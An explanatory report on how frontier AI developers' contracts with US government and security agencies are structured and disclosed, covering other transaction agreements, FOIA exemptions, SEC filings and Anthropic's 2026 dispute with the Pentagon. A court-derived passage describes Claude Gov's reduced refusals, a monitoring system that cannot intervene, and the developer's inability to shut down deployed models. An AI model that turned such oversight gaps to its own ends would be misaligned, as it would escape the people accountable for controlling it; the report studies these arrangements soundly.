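# Public disclosure of frontier AI companies' contracts with governments and security agencies

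## What do these contracts consist of, and who signs them?

Frontier developers are companies that build AI models among the most capable available, here mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Since 2024 they have signed agreements with government bodies including the US armed forces, civilian agencies and national laboratories. The most important customer here is the US Department of Defense, commonly called the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

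Agencies use some of these agreements to pay companies to build prototypes. They use others to buy chatbot licences, get access to a model through another firm's software, or cooperate on testing without buying anything. Few of the full texts are public. Outsiders have pieced together what they know from official notices, company posts, leaks, court filings and records that agencies released under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a US law that lets anyone request agency records, subject to listed exemptions.

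### Why anyone asks for the terms

These contracts set limits on surveillance and weapons use that no AI-specific statute sets. Congress has imposed some reporting duties on military AI but has not decided which applications the armed forces may pursue, according to a February 2026 article in Lawfare. The closest thing to a rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's own policy. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included a version of that rule in its draft of the annual defence bill, along with a ban on using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft's protections against domestic surveillance were less specific than those in other Democratic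 senators' proposals. The bill was still open on 22 October 2026, when the Center for American Progress, a think tank, called for stronger wording in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

General law, such as the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, binds the Pentagon with or without a contract. A contract can also limit uses that the government itself regards as lawful. Anthropic wanted two such limits, on mass domestic surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon objected that a private company should not decide which lawful uses are prohibited. Readers can look up the law, but unless they can also see the contract, they cannot tell whether it sets further limits or who decides when those limits apply.

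In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026) calls this arrangement "regulation by contract". She criticizes it because a contract binds only its parties and lacks the public deliberation behind a statute. But the Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, and according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026), its demands on bidders can still become de facto rules beyond military systems.

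Tillipman sees more protection in the technical controls that a company keeps over its running model than in the wording of its contract. When the government breaks a term, a contractor under ordinary procurement law usually has to keep working and claim money later, and a right to terminate helps only after the disputed use has happened. Tillipman's view seems right, but whether a company may keep those controls switched on also depends on its contract, and the published excerpts of OpenAI's contract do not settle that question.

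### Outline of events, 2024 to 2026

A contract's ceiling, which appears several times below, is the most that the contract may pay.

- August 2024: The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, as R&D World reported.
- November 2024: Anthropic joined the defence contractor Palantir and Amazon Web Services to bring its Claude models into secure government systems, while Microsoft had approval to offer OpenAI's models to Pentagon agencies through its Azure cloud, according to Hays (2024), in *The new 'land grab' for AI companies*.
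- 16 June 2025: OpenAI (2025) announced a pilot contract with the Pentagon with a ceiling of $200 million.
- 14 July 2025: The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, in a statement by CDAO (2025), announced awards with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI alongside OpenAI's.
- August and September 2025: The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, began a run of discounted offers when GSA (2025) made ChatGPT Enterprise available at $1 per agency.
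- January 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" wording into the Pentagon's contracts for AI services within 180 days.
- 27 February 2026: Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop its two limits, and hours later OpenAI announced a new Pentagon deal of its own.
- 1 May 2026: The Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported.
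- 8 September 2026: More than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, became the basis of The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), after a FOIA lawsuit.
- 10 September 2026: OpenAI and GSA announced a multi-year successor to the 2025 offer, with no licence fee and half-price usage, in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026).
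- 25 September 2026: A federal appeals court ruled for the Pentagon, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### The forms an agreement takes

How far a company can limit the use of its model depends partly on how the agency buys it. *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Tillipman, Washington Technology, 2026) describes the purchasing routes. When an agency buys AI as an ordinary commercial product, the contract starts from the seller's standard terms, including its acceptable-use policy. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main federal rulebook for contracts, then limits what else the agency may demand. A fully negotiated procurement gives the agency more freedom to set terms but takes longer, and agencies often avoid it for AI.

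The Pentagon's $200 million awards are other transaction agreements for prototypes. The odd name means a transaction other than a standard contract, grant or cooperative agreement. The Federal Acquisition Regulation does not govern it, so the two sides begin with what auditors in GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's Government Accountability Office, call a "blank sheet of paper". The Pentagon may use the form for a prototype only if at least one of these conditions holds:

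- a company that does not ordinarily work for the Pentagon (a "nontraditional" contractor) or a nonprofit research institution takes part
- all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors
- government and industry share the cost in a specified way
- a senior procurement official approves the deal because of exceptional circumstances

OpenAI's award rests on nontraditional participation, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial database's entry for that agreement.

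The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* explains that no standard clauses apply by default, so almost everything is negotiable, including intellectual property and data rights. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply either, so there is a procedure for settling disputes only if the parties wrote one in. If a competitively awarded prototype succeeds, the Pentagon may move to full production without a new competition. HigherGov lists OpenAI's award as competed, so terms negotiated for a small trial could become the starting point for a much larger deal.

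The Pentagon committed $1.8 billion through other transaction agreements in fiscal 2016 and over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them the default for projects on the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway. GAO warned that these agreements could reduce accountability and transparency. Frank Kendall, a former Pentagon acquisition chief who encouraged their use in some cases, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a poorly written one makes it very hard to hold a contractor to account.

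A civilian agency is more likely to order from the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. GSA negotiates one master agreement with the seller, and agencies that order under it get those terms and have little power to change them. If the master agreement includes the company's acceptable-use policy, an individual agency generally cannot override it. The ChatGPT offer ran through this catalogue as part of OneGov, GSA's programme of government-wide deals made directly with technology companies. This form of contract is the most convenient for disclosure, because publishing one master agreement would show the baseline terms for every agency that ordered under it.

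An agency can also use a model without any agreement with the developer. It buys from an intermediary, such as a cloud company, reseller or defence contractor, that has its own commercial contract with the developer. Claude reached classified networks this way, through Palantir, whose Maven Smart System the military uses for intelligence and targeting. Similarly, a software supplier may add an AI assistant to a licence the agency already holds. The terms of the old licence carry over, and the agency would have to reopen the whole deal to change them. Tillipman points out that when an intermediary is involved, the rights and restrictions may be spread across several contracts. If the developer's terms are in its private contract with the intermediary, publishing the government's own contract would not reveal them.

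A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of intended cooperation, usually without legal force. Governments use one when they want access to a developer's models or expertise but are not buying a product. The NIST agreements of August 2024 are of this type. They normally have no price to disclose, so the main terms of interest are which models the government may test and when.

One developer often holds several of these at once, so referring to "the Anthropic contract", for example, can mislead. In July 2025 Anthropic had its new prototype agreement with the Pentagon, Claude was running inside Palantir's software, and national security agencies were using special Claude Gov models on Amazon's infrastructure. Anthropic had also just announced access for more than 10,000 staff at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

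The signatories vary too. An agreements officer, an official with special training and a warrant to make such awards, signs other transaction agreements for the government. The CDAO used its own buying authority for the 2025 awards, and OpenAI signed through a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector LLC. The same subsidiary has an agreement with US Cyber Command for "AI platform training", dated October 2025. It has drawn far less attention than the $200 million prototype award, but Cyber Command committed $3.5 million to it, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*, compared with $2.0 million on record for the prototype award.

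### The parts that could be disclosed

Whatever its form, an agreement breaks down into parts that an agency or company could publish separately. Not every agreement has all of them.

| Part | What it covers | What has come out in one case |
|---|---|---|
| Parties and dates | The legal entities and offices that sign, and the start and end | OpenAI Public Sector LLC and the CDAO, June 2025 to June 2027 (HigherGov) |
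| Ceiling and obligated amount | The most the contract may pay, and the money committed so far | $200,000,000 and $1,999,998 at the time of OpenAI's award |
| Work statement | Tasks and deliverables | Prototypes, briefings, tabletop exercises and risk forecasts in the 2025 awards (The Intercept) |
| Usage restrictions | Uses that the contract, or a company policy it refers to, forbids or limits | OpenAI's 2025 condition that all uses fit its own usage policies |
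| Model-access terms | Which models or special versions, on which networks, with which safety settings, and when | The existence of Claude Gov, a version for national security customers |
| Company staff inside the agency | Who works there, where, and on what | OpenAI engineers whom the Pentagon can post to combatant commands |
| Oversight and audit rights | Who may monitor use, inspect records and check compliance | A "System Oversight" section in OpenAI's February 2026 amendment, blacked out in full |
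| Data rights | Who owns and may reuse inputs, outputs and fine-tuned models | Anthropic's plan for prototypes fine-tuned on Pentagon data, with no word on who owns them |
| Termination | Who may end the agreement, with what notice, and what happens to running systems | OpenAI's statement that it could terminate if the government broke the terms |
| Modifications | Numbered, signed amendments, such as P00003 | A one-year extension of OpenAI's prototype agreement |

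Later modifications may leave a contract published as first signed badly out of date within months. The Pentagon added deliverables to the 2025 awards as the work went on, and the break with Anthropic came during talks over a later amendment.

### What the Pentagon announced in July 2025

The announcement of 14 July 2025 is fairly typical of what the public learns without a leak or a lawsuit. The CDAO named four companies, gave the $200 million ceiling for each, and described the work as "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". Agentic software carries out tasks in steps rather than only producing text as a plain chatbot does. The office also mentioned other ways its staff were already getting commercial models, including the Advana data platform, Maven and an Army workspace powered by a product called Ask Sage.

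That covers the parties, the ceiling and a phrase from the work statement. The office referred to "contract awards" without naming the form of agreement. It gave no obligated amounts, end dates, model versions or limits on use, and it said nothing about staff, oversight, data, termination or changes to the deals.

The companies disclosed a few more details. Anthropic stated that its award was a two-year prototype other transaction agreement. OpenAI had already written in June that every use must be consistent with its usage policies. That restriction is weaker than it sounds, because a company can rewrite its own policies, as OpenAI did in 2024 when it removed its outright ban on "military and warfare" use.

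The four contracts' ceilings add up to $800 million, but Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* warned at the time that the Pentagon would spend that much only if it took up every option on every contract. GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* reports that the Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at the award, about one per cent of the ceiling given in the headline. At the end of March 2026 the database record for that agreement still showed a total of $2.0 million, though later work may be recorded under other award numbers.

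Accounts of the work also differed. OpenAI described improving administrative operations and gave health care for service members, acquisition data and cyber defence as examples. The Pentagon's award notice for the same agreement refers to "both warfighting and enterprise domains". The contract language that The Intercept obtained fourteen months later is blunter. The prototypes were to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", and "autonomous systems" were among the areas in which the parties hoped to refine the models.

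Official practice had hardly changed by the following spring. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the release on the eight deals of May 2026, listed the companies and the classified network levels, and gave the purpose as "lawful operational use". SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, was listed in its place. The Pentagon published no contract values, models or other terms. A New York Times story in the Miami Herald added that, according to the Pentagon, the companies had accepted "any lawful use" of their technology.

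The July 2025 announcement did not state the limits on use, which turned out to be its most important omission. Anthropic maintains that its Pentagon contracts had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons as use cases. The Pentagon broke with the company over these two uses seven months after the announcement.

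## What must be made public by law, and what may be withheld?

US agencies must publish award amounts, spending records and lists of civilian AI uses, and publicly traded companies must tell investors about certain contracts. No general rule makes an agency publish the full text of an AI contract, and no US law required the Pentagon to state the limits on use in its July 2025 announcement. Anyone who wants to read the terms usually has to request the contract under FOIA and then contest whatever the agency redacts.

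### The June 2025 award notice

The Pentagon posts short notices of its larger awards (in 2025, those worth $7.5 million or more) each working day. It posted the notice for OpenAI's prototype agreement on 16 June 2025. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012* reproduces the full notice beside the federal contract data entry for the same agreement, and the two differ on several points.

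| Item | Pentagon notice, June 2025 | Contract data, last changed March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $200,000,000 | Potential award of $1,999,999 |
| Money committed | $1,999,998 | $2.0 million |
| End date | July 2026 (estimated) | 15 June 2027, moved from 15 June 2026 |
| Place of work | Mainly the National Capital Region, around Washington | Las Vegas, Nevada |
| Competition | Not stated | "Competed", with the number of bidders "not applicable" |
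| Source of funds | Fiscal 2025 research, development, test and evaluation budget | Not shown |

Either record is misleading on its own, because the database lists the agreement at $2 million and the notice gives an end date of July 2026. The database does not explain the missing $198 million. Officials may enter only the work they have ordered and leave out the ceiling. If so, the daily notice is the only official record of how large the deal could become.

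The notice also identifies the company's legal entity, the contracting office and the type of agreement, a "fixed amount" prototype, under which the government pays a set sum and does not reimburse costs. It includes the agreement's number, HQ0883-25-9-0012, which FOIA requesters can cite to make clear which document they want.

One sentence describes the work, as prototypes for "critical national security challenges". As with the July announcement, a reader does not learn which models OpenAI would supply, what limits applied to their use, who would oversee that use, who would own the data or how either side could end the agreement.

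The Pentagon uses much the same format for ships, fuel and building repairs. Readers can see where public money is going, which is probably what they want to know about most purchases. The format has no place to list restrictions on how the buyer may use the product, because few suppliers impose any.

### Spending databases

Federal agencies enter their contracts, and each later modification, in the Federal Procurement Data System. The public can search those entries on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website. Commercial sites such as HigherGov also republish them. Pentagon entries become public only after 90 days, a delay meant to stop adversaries from inferring military activity from purchases. Agencies leave out classified contracts.

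An entry lists the parties, dates, obligated amount, awarding office and whether the contract has been modified, but includes none of the contract's text. A researcher can see that the Pentagon signed an amendment on a given day and added no money, but cannot tell whether the amendment changed a delivery date or removed a ban on surveillance. When an agency buys through a reseller or a defence contractor, the entry appears under that firm's name and may not mention the developer.

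Agencies do not have to report other transaction agreements to USAspending.gov, the better-known public site, and this gap matters for the Pentagon's AI deals. They must report "federal awards", a term that currently covers grants, loans and cooperative agreements, among other things, according to Bill Sponsor's *Stop Secret Spending Act of 2025*. The Senate passed a bill to add other transaction agreements on 10 June 2026, according to Legilist's *Stop Secret Spending Act of 2025*. The House passed its own version on 20 July, the date on the text in U.S. Congress' *Stop Secret Spending Act of 2025* (2026). By late July the two chambers had not agreed on a single bill. Either version would add spending data, but neither would change whether the terms of the agreements are public.

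An agency that awards a large standard contract without full competition must generally also post a written justification explaining why only that supplier would do. This requirement does not apply to other transaction agreements.

### Use-case inventories and White House buying rules

Civilian agencies have to publish an annual list of the ways they use AI. An executive order first required this in December 2020, and two years later Congress made it a statutory duty for five years in the Advancing American AI Act. The current instructions are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025 to replace a Biden-era memorandum.

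An inventory entry describes a use, its purpose and its stage of development. The agency marks whether the use is "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. High-impact uses require testing before deployment, an impact assessment and human oversight. In its 2024 template, OMB also asked for the identification numbers of any contracts behind a use, so readers could match the use to a spending record.

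These inventories are the only routine official source on what agencies do with AI after buying it, but M-25-21 exempts the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from compiling them, which is a serious limitation. The memorandum also excludes AI that forms part of a national security system, a legal category that covers intelligence work, command of military forces and weapons. Civilian agencies may leave out sensitive entries too.

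OMB issued a companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, on the same day. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued from about the start of October 2025, and it also excludes national security systems. Agencies must include contract terms on several matters that outsiders would like to read about, such as who owns data and intellectual property. The terms must also bar the vendor from training publicly available models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies must also guard against dependence on one supplier.

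M-25-22 does not require agencies to publish those terms. It directs GSA to build an online repository of purchasing resources, but only for federal staff. Officials negotiating with a frontier developer may therefore benefit from clauses and prices that other agencies have obtained, but the public cannot see them.

A third memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. It carries out President Trump's July 2025 order against what the order called "woke AI", and requires contracts for large language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Agencies must obtain the vendor's acceptable-use policy and documentation about the model, among other items. The public has no automatic right to these documents, but once an agency holds one, it is generally an agency record that anyone can request.

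### How a FOIA request runs

FOIA covers records that a federal agency has created or obtained and still controls, but not a company's own files. Palantir's private contract with Anthropic, for example, would be subject to FOIA only if an agency had obtained a copy.

The requester writes to the agency and describes the records well enough for staff to find them. The agency then has 20 working days to decide whether to comply. It may take another ten in "unusual circumstances", such as when it must collect files from several offices or consult another agency. In those cases, it may take longer still if it offers the requester a chance to narrow the request. Journalists can ask for faster handling if they show an urgent need to inform the public about government activity.

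The deadline applies to the agency's decision, and the documents can come later. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, held that by the deadline an agency must have gathered and reviewed the records and told the requester what it will release, what it will withhold and why. Agencies often miss the deadline. According to the Justice Department, they received about 1.5 million requests in fiscal 2024 and ended the year with a backlog of more than 260,000.

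When a requested file contains a company's information, a 1987 executive order generally requires the agency to notify the company and let it object before release. The company can propose redactions line by line. If the agency decides to release the material anyway, the company may sue to stop it, which is known as a reverse FOIA case. The requester, who has not seen the document, has no equivalent role in this process.

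A requester who is refused has at least 90 days to appeal within the agency, which then has 20 working days to answer. After that, the requester can sue in federal district court. If the agency misses its deadline for answering the original request, the requester can sue at once without appealing first. The judge considers the matter afresh and may read the disputed pages in private, and the agency must justify each item it withholds. Agencies usually support their case with an index that lists every redaction and the exemption claimed for it. A requester who substantially wins may recover legal fees.

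A lawsuit mainly gives the requester a timetable, since judges can order an agency to process a set number of pages each month. The Intercept had to sue to get the Pentagon's AI contracts, and the Pentagon still blacked out much of what it released.

### What an agency may withhold

FOIA has nine exemptions, four of which are most relevant to AI contracts. Exemptions apply to information, not whole documents, so an agency must release any part of a contract that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Since Congress amended the Act in 2016, an agency may withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure.

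**Classified information (Exemption 1).** The agency may withhold information that officials have properly classified under the president's executive order on secrecy. The order lists the eligible subjects, which include military plans, weapons and intelligence activities, and forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. Courts usually defer to officials' classification decisions. If a contract for a classified network has an unclassified main text and secret annexes, the agency should release the main text. If even the existence of a deal is secret, the agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records.

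**Exemption 3** of FOIA covers information that another statute protects. For the Pentagon's prototype awards, the main such statute is section 4021 of title 10 of the US Code. It applies to documents that a company submits in a process that could lead to an "other transaction" agreement. The company's proposal and supporting documents, and any business plan or technical information it submitted in confidence, are exempt from FOIA for five years after the Pentagon receives them. A proposal received in May 2025 would be exempt until May 2030, even if no one could show that it was commercially sensitive.

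That protection covers what the company submits. The signed agreement is a separate record, and the statute does not give the Pentagon general permission to withhold it. The distinction is less clear when the parties copy parts of the proposal into the agreement as its work statement. In ordinary defence procurement, a parallel statute stops protecting a proposal once the contract sets it out or incorporates it. The text of Section 4021 has no such exception, so a company has a better argument for keeping these passages secret in a prototype agreement than in a standard contract. Intelligence agencies have their own, broader statutes, such as a 1959 law that protects information about the National Security Agency's organization and activities.

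**Confidential commercial information (Exemption 4).** This exemption covers trade secrets and "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person or company. For 45 years, most courts required proof that disclosure would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

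The case began when the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food stamps. The paper won at trial because the judge found that disclosure would do the retailers little competitive damage. The government did not appeal, so a retailers' trade association did. The justices held, by six votes to three, that "confidential" should have its ordinary meaning. Information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and has provided it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

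A company therefore has to show that it keeps the information to itself, which is far easier than proving competitive harm. The court did not decide whether the company also needs an assurance of confidentiality from the government. In guidance issued that October, the Justice Department advised agencies to look for an express or implied assurance, and to treat information as unprotected if they had indicated beforehand that they would publish it.

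The exemption has limits. A company cannot easily call something private after publishing it, which rules out the usage policies on developers' own websites and any contract clause that a company has quoted in a blog post. The information must also be commercial in itself, as the D.C. Circuit said in 2023 in a case about the Bureau of Prisons' purchases of execution drugs, where the government had stressed the trouble suppliers would face if they were named. In July 2025 another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, refused to treat federal contractors' workforce diversity reports as commercial information.

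Exemption 4 is also limited to information "obtained from a person." A discount that OpenAI offered, or a technical account of the filters in its safety stack, clearly came from OpenAI, but a clause that Pentagon lawyers drafted and put into every AI contract did not. Negotiated wording is harder to classify because both sides contributed to it, and courts have sometimes protected negotiated figures such as royalty rates. On balance, Exemption 4 looks like a strong ground for withholding prices and engineering detail and a weak one for withholding a standard "all lawful purposes" clause.

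It is less clear how far the 2016 harm requirement restores what *Argus Leader* removed. A federal trial court in Washington ruled in 2019 that an agency must still explain how disclosure would genuinely damage the company's economic or business interests. But the harm requirement does not apply where a law forbids disclosure, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to release much of this material without legal authority. The risk of prosecution gives officials a personal reason to black out passages when they are unsure whether they are confidential.

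**Internal deliberation (Exemption 5).** Agencies may withhold internal advice and drafts that came before a decision, as well as communications with their lawyers. A memo in which Pentagon staff debate whether to accept a company's limits would normally qualify, but the signed contract would not, because it records the decision. Drafts exchanged between the two sides are hard to withhold under this exemption, since the Supreme Court held in 2001 that it does not cover communications from outside parties pursuing their own interests with the agency. The court has also recognized some protection for the government's own commercial information, but only until the contract is awarded.

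To withhold a usage restriction, an agency has to show that the particular wording is secret for national security reasons, falls under another statute or is the company's confidential commercial information. None of the four exemptions covers usage restrictions as a category. A requester with the time and money to sue therefore has a reasonable argument for seeing such a clause, at least in an unclassified agreement.

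### What companies must tell investors

Securities law requires disclosure even when nobody has requested it. A company that offers shares to the public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and afterwards annual and quarterly reports. The SEC's Regulation S-K sets out most of what these filings must contain. The company must describe its business, including any dependence on particular customers and any material part of the business in which the government could terminate contracts or renegotiate profits. Information is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

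The company must also file as exhibits the text of material contracts outside the ordinary course of business. A contract that ordinarily accompanies its business, such as a sale to a customer, is normally exempt unless the business substantially depends on it. A listed company must report a material agreement outside the ordinary course within four business days of signing it.

Even when a company files a contract, it may black out terms that are not material and that it treats as private or confidential. The SEC also used to require that disclosure be likely to cause competitive harm, but it dropped that condition in 2020, citing *Argus Leader*. The company does not need prior permission, although SEC staff can ask for the unredacted text.

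Anthropic's 2026 share offering is the best available test of this channel, because few companies have had a more public dispute with a government customer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October with 33 numbered exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews them by type. They include charter documents, financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, office leases, a credit agreement and a chip lease, but no contract with a government agency.

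The exhibits make many commercial terms public. For example, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash for chip rent, at 9 per cent interest in normal conditions. Anthropic used the SEC's redaction rule to remove other terms, including the prices of chip units and the revenue targets on which some of Google's funding depends. A Pentagon contract, if filed, would probably have had its prices redacted and much of the rest left readable.

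Anthropic's revenue figures offer a simple explanation for its absence. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that customers who each spent at least $100,000 brought Anthropic $26.1 billion in the year to September 2026, or 74 per cent of its revenue, which implies a total of about $35 billion. The Pentagon award's full $200 million ceiling is roughly 0.6 per cent of that. Sacra also reports that no single customer accounted for more than 10 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Accounting rules generally count the federal government as one customer for this purpose, which suggests that Anthropic's total direct federal sales did not exceed that share.

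Anthropic had to tell investors about the dispute because it could affect the entire company. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) carried a report by Reuters, which saw the prospectus before its public release. Anthropic described the Pentagon's supply-chain designation and the president's February order that agencies stop using its models, and warned that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" as a result. It added that selling to government agencies carries further risks, including a change in the government's view of the company or its technology.

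Anthropic also disclosed that in June 2026 the Commerce Department had imposed export restrictions on two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both models for all customers to ensure compliance, and restored them after the government lifted the restrictions. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections, regardless of how the litigation ends. Investors can weigh these risks without knowing the wording of the disputed clauses.

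Alphabet, Google's parent company, has even less reason to disclose its government terms. Its annual reports present Google Cloud as a single segment and do not separate out government customers. Alphabet's revenue was about $350 billion in 2024, so a $200 million award spread over two years would be less than 0.1 per cent of one year's revenue. Even if the Pentagon doubled the award or persuaded Google to drop every restriction on use, the change would be too small to be material on financial grounds alone.

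The SEC may loosen these rules. In January 2026, its chairman, Paul Atkins, invited comments on a broad revision of Regulation S-K to cut what companies must disclose. Anthropic's exhibits in October still cited the existing redaction rule.

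## What did Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon bring into the open?

Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon revealed details that neither side had announced, including how far the company had loosened its rules for military customers, how little it could monitor their use of Claude, and what the two sides said in three months of negotiations. The lawsuits did not make a complete contract public. Most of the new information comes from emails, a four-page Pentagon memo and sworn statements by Anthropic executives.

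In a lawsuit, unlike a FOIA request, each side files what helps its case, and the public can usually read those papers unless the judge seals them. A company that would fight to keep its contract terms out of a FOIA release may describe them in detail when it needs a court's help. If the case challenges an agency's decision, the agency also has to file the administrative record, which contains the documents behind that decision.

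### What Anthropic had published before 2026

Anthropic's usage policy for ordinary customers was already on its website. It forbids, among other things, designing weapons and surveilling people without their consent, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). In June 2024 the company announced exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, but said its bans on weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations still applied to them.

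The public also knew that Palantir and Amazon had been providing Claude on secure government networks since late 2024, but not what terms those companies had accepted. Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in June 2025. The court papers later showed that the Pentagon had been using them through partners' platforms since that March.

### The terms for Claude Gov

Anthropic filed its complaint in San Francisco on 9 March 2026, and its executives later gave sworn declarations. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August, gives the fullest public account of the military terms. The table combines her findings with the complaint's description of how Claude Gov responds to requests.

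| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | The model is less prone to refuse work on classified documents, military operations or threat analysis |
| Monitoring | Software detects harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervenes | Software records a risk score for prompts but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
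| Usage policy | The general policy applies | By January 2026 a looser policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection |

The permission for offensive cyber operations goes well beyond the intelligence analysis that Anthropic announced in 2024. The Pentagon's version of the policy banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans" throughout.

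Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban. Judge Lin described the policy as "a purely contractual limit" and found that the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. If military staff had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic could probably have learned of it only from a partner, a leak or the press. Tillipman argues that a company's technical controls protect more than its contract wording does, which, if true, left Anthropic in a weak position.

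The declarations also state that Anthropic gave each new model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors, and from then on could not access it, alter it or shut it down. A deployed model does not change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before the Pentagon approves it. The government did not contest this account.

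The restrictions appear to have reached the Pentagon indirectly. According to the federal court for the Northern District of California, "platform partners" had agreed to the military usage policy. The Pentagon's memo refers to the terms of service in Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor".

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a version of Claude for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage policy and accept a clause letting the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic alleges that the Pentagon later extended the demand to every current and future deployment and sent partial contract language.

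Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defence, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

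Anthropic's argument about weapons concerned reliability, since it had neither trained nor tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, it argued that Congress had written the existing law before AI could analyse Americans' data on a large scale, and that Claude might gather more information about them than the user intended. Amodei wrote in January that the proposals came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were not meant to second-guess military operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

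In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon "may choose its contractors" and negotiate its terms. The company objected that Hegseth had bypassed the ordinary procurement rules and used a law against sabotage to punish it for its public statements and its bargaining position.

The Pentagon's case starts from democratic control of the armed forces. The president and the officials he appoints decide how to fight, within the law, and unlike a supplier, they answer to voters. If a supplier's contract forbids a lawful use, a company executive has in effect decided what the military may do. Hegseth called this "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". At the February meeting, he described Anthropic's concerns as "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them.

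Michael also objected that a commander in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for Anthropic to grant an exception to one of its bans. According to his declaration, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get one. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit case, similarly argued that a supplier able to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

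The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to refuse Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else. It is a weaker reason to exclude the company as a security threat, since Anthropic had stated its limits openly and offered to leave. Anthropic's reliability argument is stronger on weapons than on surveillance. A developer knows better than its customer what it has tested, but legislatures normally decide how far the state may watch its citizens.

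### The designation and the rulings

On 27 February, after Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, an order the government later conceded had no legal basis.

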